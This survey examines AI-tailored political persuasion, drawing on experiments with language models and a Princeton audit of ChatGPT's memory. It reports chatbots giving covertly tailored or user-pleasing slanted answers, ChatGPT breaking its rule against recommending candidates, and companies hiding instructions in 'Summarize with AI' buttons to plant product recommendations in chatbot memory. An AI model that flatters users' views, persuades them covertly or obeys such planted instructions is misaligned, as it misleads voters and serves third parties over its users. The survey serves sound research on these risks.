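In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) offer a view that applies both to people shown the reminder and to people not shown it. They examine the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and send them targeted messages that shape their behaviour. They consider three common objections, that this practice invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them. Each objection has an *interactional* version, about what one party does to another in a particular dealing, and a *structural* version, about the arrangement of power that many such dealings add up to. They argue that the structural version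 is stronger in each case, and that the underlying problem is legitimacy. For the voting reminder, the question is who has the right to decide which half of the electorate receives it from a service that nearly everybody uses. A company could send only true messages and still have no right to make that decision.

It also matters whether voters can compare what they hear. *The price of precision* (Barocas, 2012) discusses the harm that voter microtargeting might do to the democratic process, and one worry in that debate is that people who see different material can't contest what others have been told. Suppose a candidate tells farmers that he will cut a water tax and tells city residents that he will repair the pipes the tax pays for. Both statements might be true, and if both groups hear both, somebody will ask how he plans to pay for the pipes. If each group hears only one, neither has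 a reason to ask, and his opponent can't ask on their behalf without knowing what he said.

One defense of targeted messages is that politicians have always told different crowds different things. Jennifer McArdle traces the practice to Cicero's Rome, where she thinks it arguably made politics more democratic by helping a man from outside the nobility win office. A candidate who talks to students about school fees and to pensioners about pensions seems to do nothing wrong. Relevant messages also save listeners from spending their limited time on policies that will never affect them. In Marketplace's *Targeted political advertising could change how and whether people vote*, Harvard Business School professor John Deighton gives the advertiser's view that the alternative to precise targeting is waste.

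The argument from tradition is weaker than it looks, because outsiders could see the messages sent by older methods. Reporters attended speeches, and anybody could pick up one of the Kennedy campaign's pamphlets. A candidate who contradicted himself between towns risked his opponent noticing. Dark posts remove much of that risk. Epstein and colleagues add that a rival can answer a campaign's billboard with its own, but only the platform can put a platform reminder into people's feeds.

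The argument from relevance is better, but it only covers selecting what is useful to the listener. McArdle describes two women who opened the same Republican website, one in Clemson, South Carolina, and the other in Manhattan. The first saw headlines about gun rights and the party's opposition to abortion. The second never saw them, because a statistical model predicted that she probably supported some gun control and a right to abortion. If the model was right, those headlines mattered a great deal to her vote. The site selected material she would like, which meant leaving out some of what was most relevant to her. Relevance can't justify withholding a voting reminder at all, since a reminder is equally useful to supporters of either party.

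A harder objection is that political parties do what Zittrain fears. A party's volunteers knock on its supporters' doors, remind them to vote and walk past the other houses. Hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the people they skip. So reaching only one side isn't enough to make a true reminder wrong.

The volunteers differ from the platform in a few ways that seem to matter. Everybody knows that they work for a party, and the other party has volunteers too, so a voter whom one side skips is likely to hear from the other. In Zittrain's example, users take Facebook for a neutral service, and it uses information they gave it for other reasons. If Facebook announced that it would remind only the supporters of one party, the objection about secrecy would disappear, and the objection about trust would be much weaker. The structural objection would remain, because a single company could still tip an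 election and its rivals would have no comparable means of tipping it back.

The "Deterrence" list is harder to defend by this comparison, because a campaign that sends people material in the hope that they will give up on voting is acting on them in a way that a party skipping their house is not. Telling people the truth about a candidate they support isn't wrong in itself, even if it makes them less enthusiastic. But the campaign chose these recipients for an aim it would have been embarrassed to print on the advertisement, and many people would probably call that wrong even if every word in the advertisement were true.

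### Milgrom's sceptical listener

Another defence of selective truth, from economics, is that listeners can look after themselves because they know that a speaker with something to sell will leave things out. Paul Milgrom made this idea precise in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He considered a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who knows that the seller wants the sale. Under his conditions, the seller gains nothing by hiding facts.

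For example, suppose a candidate's record on some issue has a score of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The candidate knows his score and can either prove it without effort or expense, or say nothing. Voters support him in proportion to the score they expect him to have.

1. If every candidate kept quiet, voters would expect the average score, which is 2. A candidate with a 3 or a 4 would do better by proving it, so he speaks up.
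2. Voters know this, so they conclude that a silent candidate has a 0, a 1 or a 2, which average 1. Now a candidate with a 2 does better by speaking.
3. Silence then means a 0 or a 1, with an average of 0.5, so a candidate with a 1 also speaks.
4. Only a candidate with a 0 has nothing to gain from speaking. Voters take silence to mean 0, and they are right.

The voters end up knowing everything, even though nobody forced the candidate to disclose it. If political advertising or chatbots worked this way, rules about selection would be much less necessary, because each listener would correct for whatever the speaker left out.

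The argument holds only if voters know which way the speaker wants to sway them, know that he has the information, and notice that he has left something out. The last condition fails when a system tailors its message to a reader without the reader knowing.

In this version of the earlier housing example, a renter doesn't know whether the measure will raise or lower rent. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the renter scores an increase as −6 and a decrease as +6. The renter reads one message about the measure, which has room for one true fact on one of four subjects, including rent.

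If the campaign sends everyone the same message on a randomly chosen subject, it leaves out rent three times in four, whether the news about rent is good or bad. The renter then learns nothing from silence about rent, and the expected effect stays at 0. If the campaign knows that this reader rents, it mentions rent whenever the news is good and picks another subject whenever it is bad. Silence then always means bad news, and a renter who knows this will take it to mean −6, just as Milgrom's voters take silence to mean 0.

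A renter who wrongly believes that the message went to everyone learns of good news, but draws no conclusion from silence when the news is bad. The table shows what three kinds of renter believe when the campaign is actually fitting its messages. The middle row is for a renter who thinks the message is equally likely to be fitted or to have gone to everyone. This renter should infer from silence a 70 per cent chance of bad news, which gives an expected effect of −2.4.

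| What the renter believes | Rent news is good (+6) | Rent news is bad (−6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message is fitted to me | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be fitted or sent to all | +6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| Everyone got this message | +6 | 0 | +3 |

The true average effect is 0, so only the first renter is right on average. The campaign gains 3 points from the last renter without saying anything false, and the renter makes no mistake in reasoning. The whole gain comes from the renter's wrong belief about how the campaign chose the message.

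This suggests an easy remedy, telling readers when a message is fitted to them. In the example, that would remove the campaign's advantage completely. But the renter can draw the right conclusion only by also knowing that the campaign wants a "yes" vote and that there is something about rent to report. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not know what a full answer would contain, or whether anybody has a stake in the answer. A label would also have done little against Titova's candidate, whose voters already understood how he chose his messages but couldn't see what he had told the other group.

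Scepticism helps even less with the voting reminder. Milgrom's argument is about what people believe, but a reminder mostly works by prompting people to do something they already believe in. A voter who suspects that Facebook favours the other side can discount whatever it shows him, but that doesn't make up for not seeing the reminder or the photographs of friends who had already voted.

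## Experiments on how much fitting a message to the person adds

The campaign in the rent example knew which fact would put a renter off, but a real campaign or chatbot has to guess and may guess badly. Researchers have built systems that make such guesses and tested them on people. The extra persuasion they report ranges from none to more than a doubling, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they compared the fitted messages with.

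### Predicting each effect and picking the largest

*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles, 2010) discusses *persuasion profiles*, which are estimates of how strongly different influence strategies work on a particular person. An online bookshop could tell one customer that critics admire a novel and another that thousands of people have bought it, record who buys, and update its estimates. The shop could use the same profile to sell something else, since a customer who trusts critics about novels may also trust experts about insurance.

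Emmanuel Hadoux and Anthony Hunter, who study computer models of argument, select arguments by subject instead of by style of appeal. The dialogue systems in *Comfort or Safety?* (2019) use labels for the concerns each argument touches and information about which concerns matter most to the user. If someone is hesitating to cycle to work, the system would mention separated lanes if they care most about safety, or the price of petrol if they care most about money. It can explain its choice by pointing to the user's own priorities. A system that picks the argument with the largest predicted effect can't give that explanation, and it would tell someone worried about safety about petrol if that had worked on others with the same worry.

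For the second kind of selection, let f(x, m) be the predicted effect of message m on a person with profile x. A tailoring system shows each person the message with the largest f(x, m). A uniform campaign shows everyone the message with the largest average f(x, m) across the audience. The tailoring gain is the difference between the two average effects.

Tailoring a message can add nothing even when people differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose a campaign is addressing equal numbers of trusting and stubborn voters. Message A moves trusting voters by 8 points and stubborn voters by 2, and message B moves them by 4 and 1. A works best for both groups, so the campaign gains nothing by sending them different messages. Tailoring helps only if different people have different best messages. If B moved stubborn voters by 5 points, A would still be the best single message, with an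 average effect of 5. Sending each group its best message would average 6.5, a gain of 1.5.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how far they agreed with a claim after each message from GPT-5. Their analysis sorted the participants into 44 whose views barely changed and 40 whose views changed a lot early on and then partly drifted back. This difference in persuadability could help a campaign decide whom to contact, but it doesn't show that the two groups needed different arguments.

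A system also has to estimate f from data, and detailed profiles make this harder. Suppose a campaign tests ten advertisements on 1,000 people each and measures opinion on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If it splits the audience in two, by party for example, each advertisement has 500 people per group, and the estimated difference between two advertisements within a group has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If it splits the audience by four two-way traits, each advertisement has about 62 people in each of 16 groups, and the standard error grows to about 4.5 points. Political messages in these experiments usually move people by only a few points, so the campaign would often pick the wrong advertisement. Statistical models reduce this problem by pooling similar groups, but they can't remove it.

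*Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, a set of slides, describes one such experiment. The researchers first asked people a set of questions and showed them advertisements at random. They tried five machine-learning methods, chose the one that best predicted people's responses, and put the fitted model on a web server. New participants then answered the same questions, and the model picked an advertisement for each of them. The slides measure the effect of targeting as the average response to these picks minus the average response to random advertisements. This comparison overstates the benefit of tailoring. In the example where A was best for everyone, random messages would move people by 3.75 points on average and the "targeted" ones by 5, but the 1.25-point gain would come entirely from dropping a bad message.

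### Choosing among finished advertisements

Ben Tappin and colleagues ran the closest test of selecting messages from a fixed stock in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), described in MIT News' *Study*. Their system chose which finished video each person saw, much as the ballot chatbot chose from eight arguments.

In the first phase, in 2022, more than 23,000 people took an online survey. A control group read basic information about a policy, and everyone else watched one of many video advertisements about it. The policy was either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the answers to predict which video would work best on which people.

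In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to see basic information only, a random video, the video that had scored best overall, or a video that the model picked using one to four of their characteristics. Testing the model on new participants matters because a model can easily look good on the data that trained it. Including the best-scoring video matters even more because it allows a comparison between personalized videos and a strong message that is the same for everyone.

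The fitted videos were on average 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single video. According to a summary of the paper by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, fitted videos on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one, so the gain on basic income, the other issue, must have been smaller than 70 per cent.

Models that used several traits did no better than a model that used one, such as party. This may reflect the estimation problem above, or party may already capture most of what makes people respond differently to a video about immigration. Either way, a law that kept campaigns from collecting detailed personal data would not have removed the gain, since many campaigns already know or can guess a voter's party.

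The researchers then had the model choose which issue to raise with each person. This did no better than showing everyone one good video that the researchers had tested in advance. It did beat an untested, untargeted campaign, so the measured benefit again depended on the comparison.

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks political campaigns would find it hard to repeat the result at scale. A company selling goods through Facebook soon learns who bought them and can adjust its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns how somebody voted. A chatbot gets more feedback than a television campaign because users reply to its arguments, although a polite reply is weaker evidence than a purchase.

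### Early tests with language models

A language model can write a new message for each profile instead of choosing from a set of existing messages. The first large test of this in politics found no gain from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited 8,587 people and collected ten facts about each, such as age, religion, occupation and party. A web application passed these facts to GPT-4, which wrote a message on one of four issues, including renewable energy and sanctions on China. GPT-4 had instructions not to make the tailoring obvious.

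Other participants read a message GPT-4 had written without any facts about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts found that these generic messages moved people by 6.20 percentage points and the fitted ones by 4.83. The difference of −1.37 points could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about −3.6 points to just under +1, so the experiment rules out a large average gain from fitting but not a gain of half a point.

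A third group read messages that GPT-4 had fitted to the wrong person. These were only about half as persuasive as the generic ones, which would be roughly 3 points. Comparing only the correctly and incorrectly fitted messages would have shown an apparent gain of nearly 2 points from tailoring. But the correctly fitted messages did no better than the generic ones, so the gap came from the incorrectly fitted messages doing worse.

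Several of the positive results come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) used generative AI to fit political advertisements to people's personalities, and found a small but consistent benefit across four studies. They estimated by simulation that if 100,000 people saw advertisements that matched their personality exactly, 2,490 more of them would be persuaded than if the advertisements had a typical degree of mismatch. Going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. But "persuaded" here means rating an advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which is a much weaker effect than changing a vote. The simulation also leaves out the option of sending everybody the advertisement with the highest average rating.

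Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), reported four studies with a total of 1,788 participants. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed messages it had not matched in these studies. Many of the outcomes were again readers' own ratings of the messages. Meguellati and colleagues also tested personality-matched ads on 400 people and found that ads written by a language model did about as well as ads written by human experts. Both sets were matched to the reader, so this experiment does not measure the gain from matching.

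*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a language model argued against people's existing views, using a generic message, a message customized to the person, or one of two kinds of interactive conversation. Nearly all of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither customization nor conversation did demonstrably better than the generic message.

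In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with these facts and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. This suggests that the facts helped, but it doesn't directly measure how much, because one version of GPT-4 could be significantly more persuasive than humans and the other not, even if the two versions were about equally persuasive.

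*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* has by far the largest sample, 76,977 people, and tested several ways of personalizing, including adding facts about the user to the model's instructions and training the model on them. Personalization added about 0.4 of a percentage point on average, which is clearly more than zero in a sample this large and also within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out.

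### Two results from 2026

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) studied donations rather than opinions. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one fitted to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one fitted to somebody else.

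In the first experiment, the fitted posts did not raise significantly more than the generic ones. In the second, fitted posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 per cent, and posts fitted to the wrong person 11.0 per cent. The gain of 2.6 percentage points over generic posts is about a quarter of a cent per post. Some of it may have come at the expense of the other charities on the page, since all six drew on the same ten-cent bonus.

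Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human-written ones, so the different result in the second must come from the new human posts, the new participants or chance. It therefore doesn't show that tailoring by language models works. The human writers in the first experiment were students and graduates in the behavioural sciences writing for other kinds of people. In the second, they were members of the public whom the researchers had asked to write for someone like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten best posts. Readers in both experiments rated GPT-4.5's fitted posts no more persuasive than its generic ones. The human writers' fitted posts got a better response than their generic ones in both experiments when readers could click "Like" or "Dislike". Someone who belongs to an audience may add something when writing for it that a model given four labels does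 not.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave the model information that people don't choose to reveal. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had expressed. In two of them, the model received the measurements after each reply, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only before the third conversation.

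In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.06 to 1.07. Opinions moved at least one point towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

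These effects are large for this field, but they may not come from the model reading people's bodily signals. When Wei and colleagues switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer a person's state and adapt to it. In a pilot, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, and in 15 per cent when it had the instructions alone. This shows that the signals changed the replies, but not that the model read the signals correctly. With the signals on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which might be more persuasive to anyone. An extra condition that gave the model another person's heart rate would help separate these explanations, as showing people posts meant for a different reader did in the donation experiments.

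After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear change in how far participants' opinions moved. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice might explain part of the drop in ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

Warnings on political advertisements have a similar problem. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies of advertisements fitted to personality, and the fitted advertisements kept an advantage. The renter in the earlier example could correct for a fitted message by noticing what it had left out. When a message is fitted in tone or style, there may be no missing fact to ask about,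 so a warning helps the reader much less.

### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the main results together with the comparison behind each.

| Experiment | What the system knew | Compared with | Extra effect of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, one issue at a time | One to four traits | Best video from an earlier test | 70 per cent larger effect |
| Tappin and colleagues, choosing the issue | Personal traits | Best video from an earlier test | None found |
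| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to ten traits | Generic GPT-4 message | −1.4 points, could be chance |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Poorly matched advertisement | Small gain in ratings |
| Argyle and colleagues | Facts about the person | Generic AI message | None found |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Opinions and personal traits | Chatbot without these facts | About 0.4 points |
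| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Four traits | Generic post | None found |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Four traits | Generic post | 2.6 per cent of a ten-cent bonus |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without signals or instructions to adapt | 0.57 points out of 7 |

The quality of the uniform message probably explains the most. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will work without testing them. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, progressive campaign workers mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters. He also reanalyses data on personality-matched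 advertisements and finds that the choice of advertisement matters far more than matching it to the person. A campaign that has never tested its messages may therefore gain more from finding one good message than from fitting a mediocre one to each reader.

Good language models make the generic message even stronger, because they can write a competent general argument quickly and at almost no cost. This leaves less for tailoring to add. But that doesn't explain why Tappin and colleagues found a gain over a strong uniform video. One possible reason is that their system selected messages rather than rewriting them. Their model had learned from thousands of responses which videos persuaded which people. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 got a list of traits and had to predict what such a person would find convincing. It may have relied on stereotypes, such as that older people worry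 about security, and a wrong guess can take the place of a stronger argument. If this explanation is right, the gain from tailoring depends less on who writes the message than on whether the system has learned from real reactions. A direct test would have one system choose among the same arguments with and without such data.

It is also unclear how much a richer profile would help. Tappin and colleagues found no gain from using four traits instead of one, and Hackenburg and Margetts found that the type and number of traits made no difference. These were all traits a pollster might ask about. None of the experiments gave a model months of someone's private conversations, which ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on. What a person has said about a sick parent or a difficult landlord bears much more directly on which argument will move them than their age does, so we can't assume that the gains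 from personalization would be as small for a chatbot with a long memory.

In a conversation, the comparison group also receives some tailoring, because a chatbot without a profile still responds to what the user says. If a user writes that they are worried about rent, the chatbot will talk about rent. The 0.4 points in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* therefore measure what extra facts about the user add to such a chatbot. They do not measure the difference between a chatbot and a fixed leaflet, or between a chatbot that picks the most effective reply and one that picks the most useful.

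The age of the models is another reason for caution. Even the two experiments from 2026 used GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model might make better use of the same facts. But better models also write better generic messages, so the gap between fitted and generic messages may not grow.

### Whether the fitted messages were true

Few of these experiments show how much a system could gain under a strict rule against falsehood. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* scored the accuracy of its chatbots' claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Caffier and colleagues told both the human writers and GPT-4.5 to avoid false claims, but that instruction alone doesn't show that the claims were true. Wei and colleagues counted turns and questions and measured the length of replies in all 96 of their conversations,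 but did not count errors.

Choosing from a set of finished videos avoids much of this difficulty, because a reviewer can check each video once, like the passages in a health program's library. If every video were true, no rule against falsehood would remove a gain like the one on immigration. A system that writes its own messages might get part of its gain by inventing details that suit the reader. A rule against falsehood would remove that part, and an experiment that doesn't check accuracy can't show how much would be left.

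None of the experiments tested a balance rule like the one in the ballot example, so it is unclear whether finding objections that a particular reader doesn't mind is as easy for real systems as it was for the invented campaign.

### One percentage point in a large electorate

In an electorate of 100 million people, a gain of one percentage point over the best uniform message is a million people, if the campaign reaches everyone and the gain means that one more person in every hundred takes its side.

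Many experiments report an average on a 0 to 100 scale, and an average shift of one point does not mean that one person in a hundred changed sides. If half of voters rate a policy at 30 and half at 70, a message that raises every rating by one point leaves the same number of people above the midpoint. If many voters are close to 50, the same shift could move more than one in a hundred across it.

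The effect also has to last until election day and turn into votes. Suppose a state has five million voters, a campaign reaches half of them, and fitting the message wins one extra person in a hundred to the candidate's position on some policy. That is 25,000 people. If the effect fades for half of them, 12,500 are left. If one in ten of those switches their vote from the rival because of it, the campaign gains 1,250 votes and the rival loses the same number, so the margin changes by 2,500. That is 0.05 per cent of the votes in the state, which would change almost no elections, though it is more than four times Bush's margin in Florida in 2000. All of these fractions are invented, and the result is proportional to each of them, so a gain of 0.4 percentage points instead of one would change the margin by 1,000.

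A rival campaign can tailor its messages too, and if both do so equally well, their gains should roughly cancel, as spending on uniform advertisements does. But a rival cannot match tailoring done by the company that runs the chatbot, just as it cannot match a platform's reminders.

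## ChatGPT's election answers with memory on and off

Most persuasion experiments give a model a short list of facts about each reader. ChatGPT collects its own facts, because its memory feature carries information from one conversation into the next. In the final days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University tested whether memory changes what ChatGPT tells people about candidates. They published the results on 18 November on CITP Blog (2026), run by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

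The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each user filled in a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. Each then installed a browser extension that sent a fixed set of questions through the user's own account. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others gave a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for in that state's Senate race.

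The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 from OpenAI, then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory. A judge's political bias would probably skew all four ratings in much the same way, so the comparison would still be valid.

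### Why each setting needs two answers

ChatGPT almost never gives the same answer twice, so two answers to one question can differ in slant even when nothing else has changed. Suppose the answer to a question scores 0 half the time and +1 half the time, whether memory is on or off. An audit that collected one answer with memory on and one with it off would find them a point apart in half of all cases. The average gap would be 0.5 points, which could be mistaken for an effect of memory. With two answers per setting, the researchers can also measure the average gap between answers that ChatGPT gave under identical conditions. That gap is also 0.5 here, and subtracting it gives the correct memory effect of 0.

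If answers scored +1 three-quarters of the time with memory on and one-quarter of the time with it off, two answers from the same setting would differ in 37.5 per cent of cases, and two from different settings would differ in 62.5 per cent. Memory accounts for the extra 25 percentage points.

In the Princeton data the excess was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers call this a 20 per cent increase over ordinary variation, which implies that two answers differ by about 0.6 standard deviations when the setting is the same and by about 0.72 when it differs. The excess was largest, at 0.24, for questions about local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron.

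### Which way the answers moved

The size of a gap doesn't show its direction, so the researchers also checked whether memory moved answers towards the user's own party. It did, by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05). Turning memory on moved the answer towards the user's party by a point or more in 19 per cent of comparisons, and away from it by a point or more in 14 per cent. The average shift towards the user's party is therefore small relative to the movement in both directions, much of which is random.

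ChatGPT's answers to Democrats moved 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democratic side, and its answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards the Republican side. The Republican shift is not statistically clear by itself. The shift was largest in voting advice for Democrats (0.24) and in local news for Republicans (0.31). Those two results passed the usual significance threshold, but they are only weak evidence because there were eight combinations of party and question type, and some could pass by chance.

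One measure that did not depend on the AI judges was the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first. Turning memory on reduced this share from 56 to 48 per cent for Democratic users. For Republican users it fell from 59 to 56 per cent, which could be chance and is in the opposite direction to the shift the judges found.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of its 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The websites it cited leaned no further left or right with memory on, and a program that measures tone found no change in how positively or negatively it described each candidate. The researchers therefore think the slant comes from what the answers emphasize. For example, two accurate reports of the same rally could differ in this way if one opened with the speaker's promises and the other with the protest outside.

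The researchers reached this explanation by elimination. Unlike Giannouris and colleagues, they did not score selection by listing the facts each answer could have included and counting which ones each user got. If their explanation is right, an evaluator who judged these answers one at a time would find very little wrong.

The ballot chatbot's selection moved both renters and homeowners towards "yes", the one result its campaign wanted. ChatGPT's memory instead moved answers for Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, 0.19 standard deviations apart. That gives neither party an obvious advantage, though each side may hear a little less that challenges its views.

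The effect is small, and the researchers say their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The audit shows what participants read, but the researchers did not ask whether the answers changed their minds. A separate project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is studying how chatbots' election answers vary between users. Its researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about chatbot bias, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

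### The same questions a week after the vote

The Princeton team repeated the test between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same states and reported it in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). They put the questions in the past tense where that made sense, so "Who should I vote for?" became "Who should I have voted for?"

| Measure | Before the vote | After the vote |
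|---|---|---|
| Slant gap from memory, beyond ordinary variation | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Shift towards the user's own party | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Outright recommendations in voting advice | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Of these, with memory on | 2 | 17 |
| Average length of voting advice | 506 words | 377 words |

After the vote, ChatGPT was much more likely to name a candidate. This had nothing to do with memory, since half of the 34 recommendations came with memory off. Most of the recommendations favoured Democrats. Before the vote, 78 per cent of the voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. The results don't show whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions.

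A rule against recommending candidates applies to single outputs. ChatGPT followed this rule less closely after the vote, and the change affected all users at once, so anyone could have noticed it by comparing a transcript from each week. The effect of memory on slant stayed about the same throughout, and no transcript from either week would have shown it.

### How memory builds a profile

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) describes two forms of ChatGPT memory, based on OpenAI's documentation. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories, which users can read and delete. It also draws directly on past conversations, but OpenAI's help pages do not explain how it selects what to use from them.

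Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the saved memories in data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European data-protection law and donated. They found 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the users. ChatGPT creates an entry by calling an internal tool, so the researchers could trace each one to the message that triggered it. Only 84 of those messages (4 per cent) contained a request such as "remember" or "store". A search for such words could miss an unusually phrased request, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 95.36 per cent of 7,051 memory updates were automatic, which is almost the same share.

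Of the 2,050 entries, 28 per cent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 per cent contained data in specially protected categories, most often about health. These shares are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with the researchers' labels only about 74 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of entries described the user's state of mind. Most of these concerned what the person wanted, but others recorded feelings or beliefs, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A list like this is a profile of the user, and a more intimate one than the age, religion and party that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4.

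ChatGPT's saved memory is mostly accurate. A language model classified 77 per cent of entries as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said and 14 per cent as logical inferences, and found weak or no support for the rest. For example, when somebody asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a system that treats a question about a subject as a sign of liking it could easily misread someone who asks about a politician.

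Outsiders can also write to the profile. The Columbia Journalism Review's overview *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that security researchers at Microsoft found 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told chatbots to remember the companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first.

When the Princeton participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations, it reported political conversations for 41 per cent of them before the election and 50 per cent after it. With memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name, rough location and usage data, so the Princeton audit measured only what memory adds to these. The Princeton researchers cite Chang and Chen (2026) as evidence that personalization affects a chatbot's responses even when the chatbot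 does not mention it.

### Answers that follow a person's inferred politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had run a similar test with invented users. They created new ChatGPT accounts and gave one persona four views typical of Republican voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. A second persona got the opposite views and a third got none. The researchers never told ChatGPT which party each persona supported. They supplied the views through memory in some tests and through custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, in others.

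Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated statements of their personas' views up to ten times without ChatGPT saving anything to memory. It saved the second persona's view on abortion only after an eight-message discussion, but then saved the views on diversity programs and gun control at the first mention.

They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican-leaning persona's answers used "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic-leaning persona's answers used "democracy" and "global". Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The study used few accounts and questions, and its analysis was largely qualitative, so it can show that the answers differed but gives little idea of how often or how much they differ for real users.

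For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. Two models then each explained a possible government policy, on a subject such as immigration or taxes, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views on a four-point scale.

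Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it mattered when the model had worked out the student's views. The researchers asked each model to describe the student's politics, and the student rated the description on a five-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate. Each extra point was associated with a 0.20 rise in how well Claude Sonnet 4's explanations matched the student's views, and a 0.12 rise for GPT 4.1 Mini. Students rated 45 per cent of Claude's descriptions and 71 per cent of GPT's as at least somewhat accurate. This might help explain why the Princeton effect is small, since many of those users had apparently told ChatGPT little about politics.

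Jain and colleagues also found that some models became more agreeable when they received a long history that contained nothing about the user. Llama 4 Scout, for example, became about 15 percentage points less likely to suggest that someone asking for personal advice had done anything wrong. Extra text alone may therefore cause some of the difference between memory on and memory off. It could explain part of the Princeton gap, but not why Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved in opposite directions.

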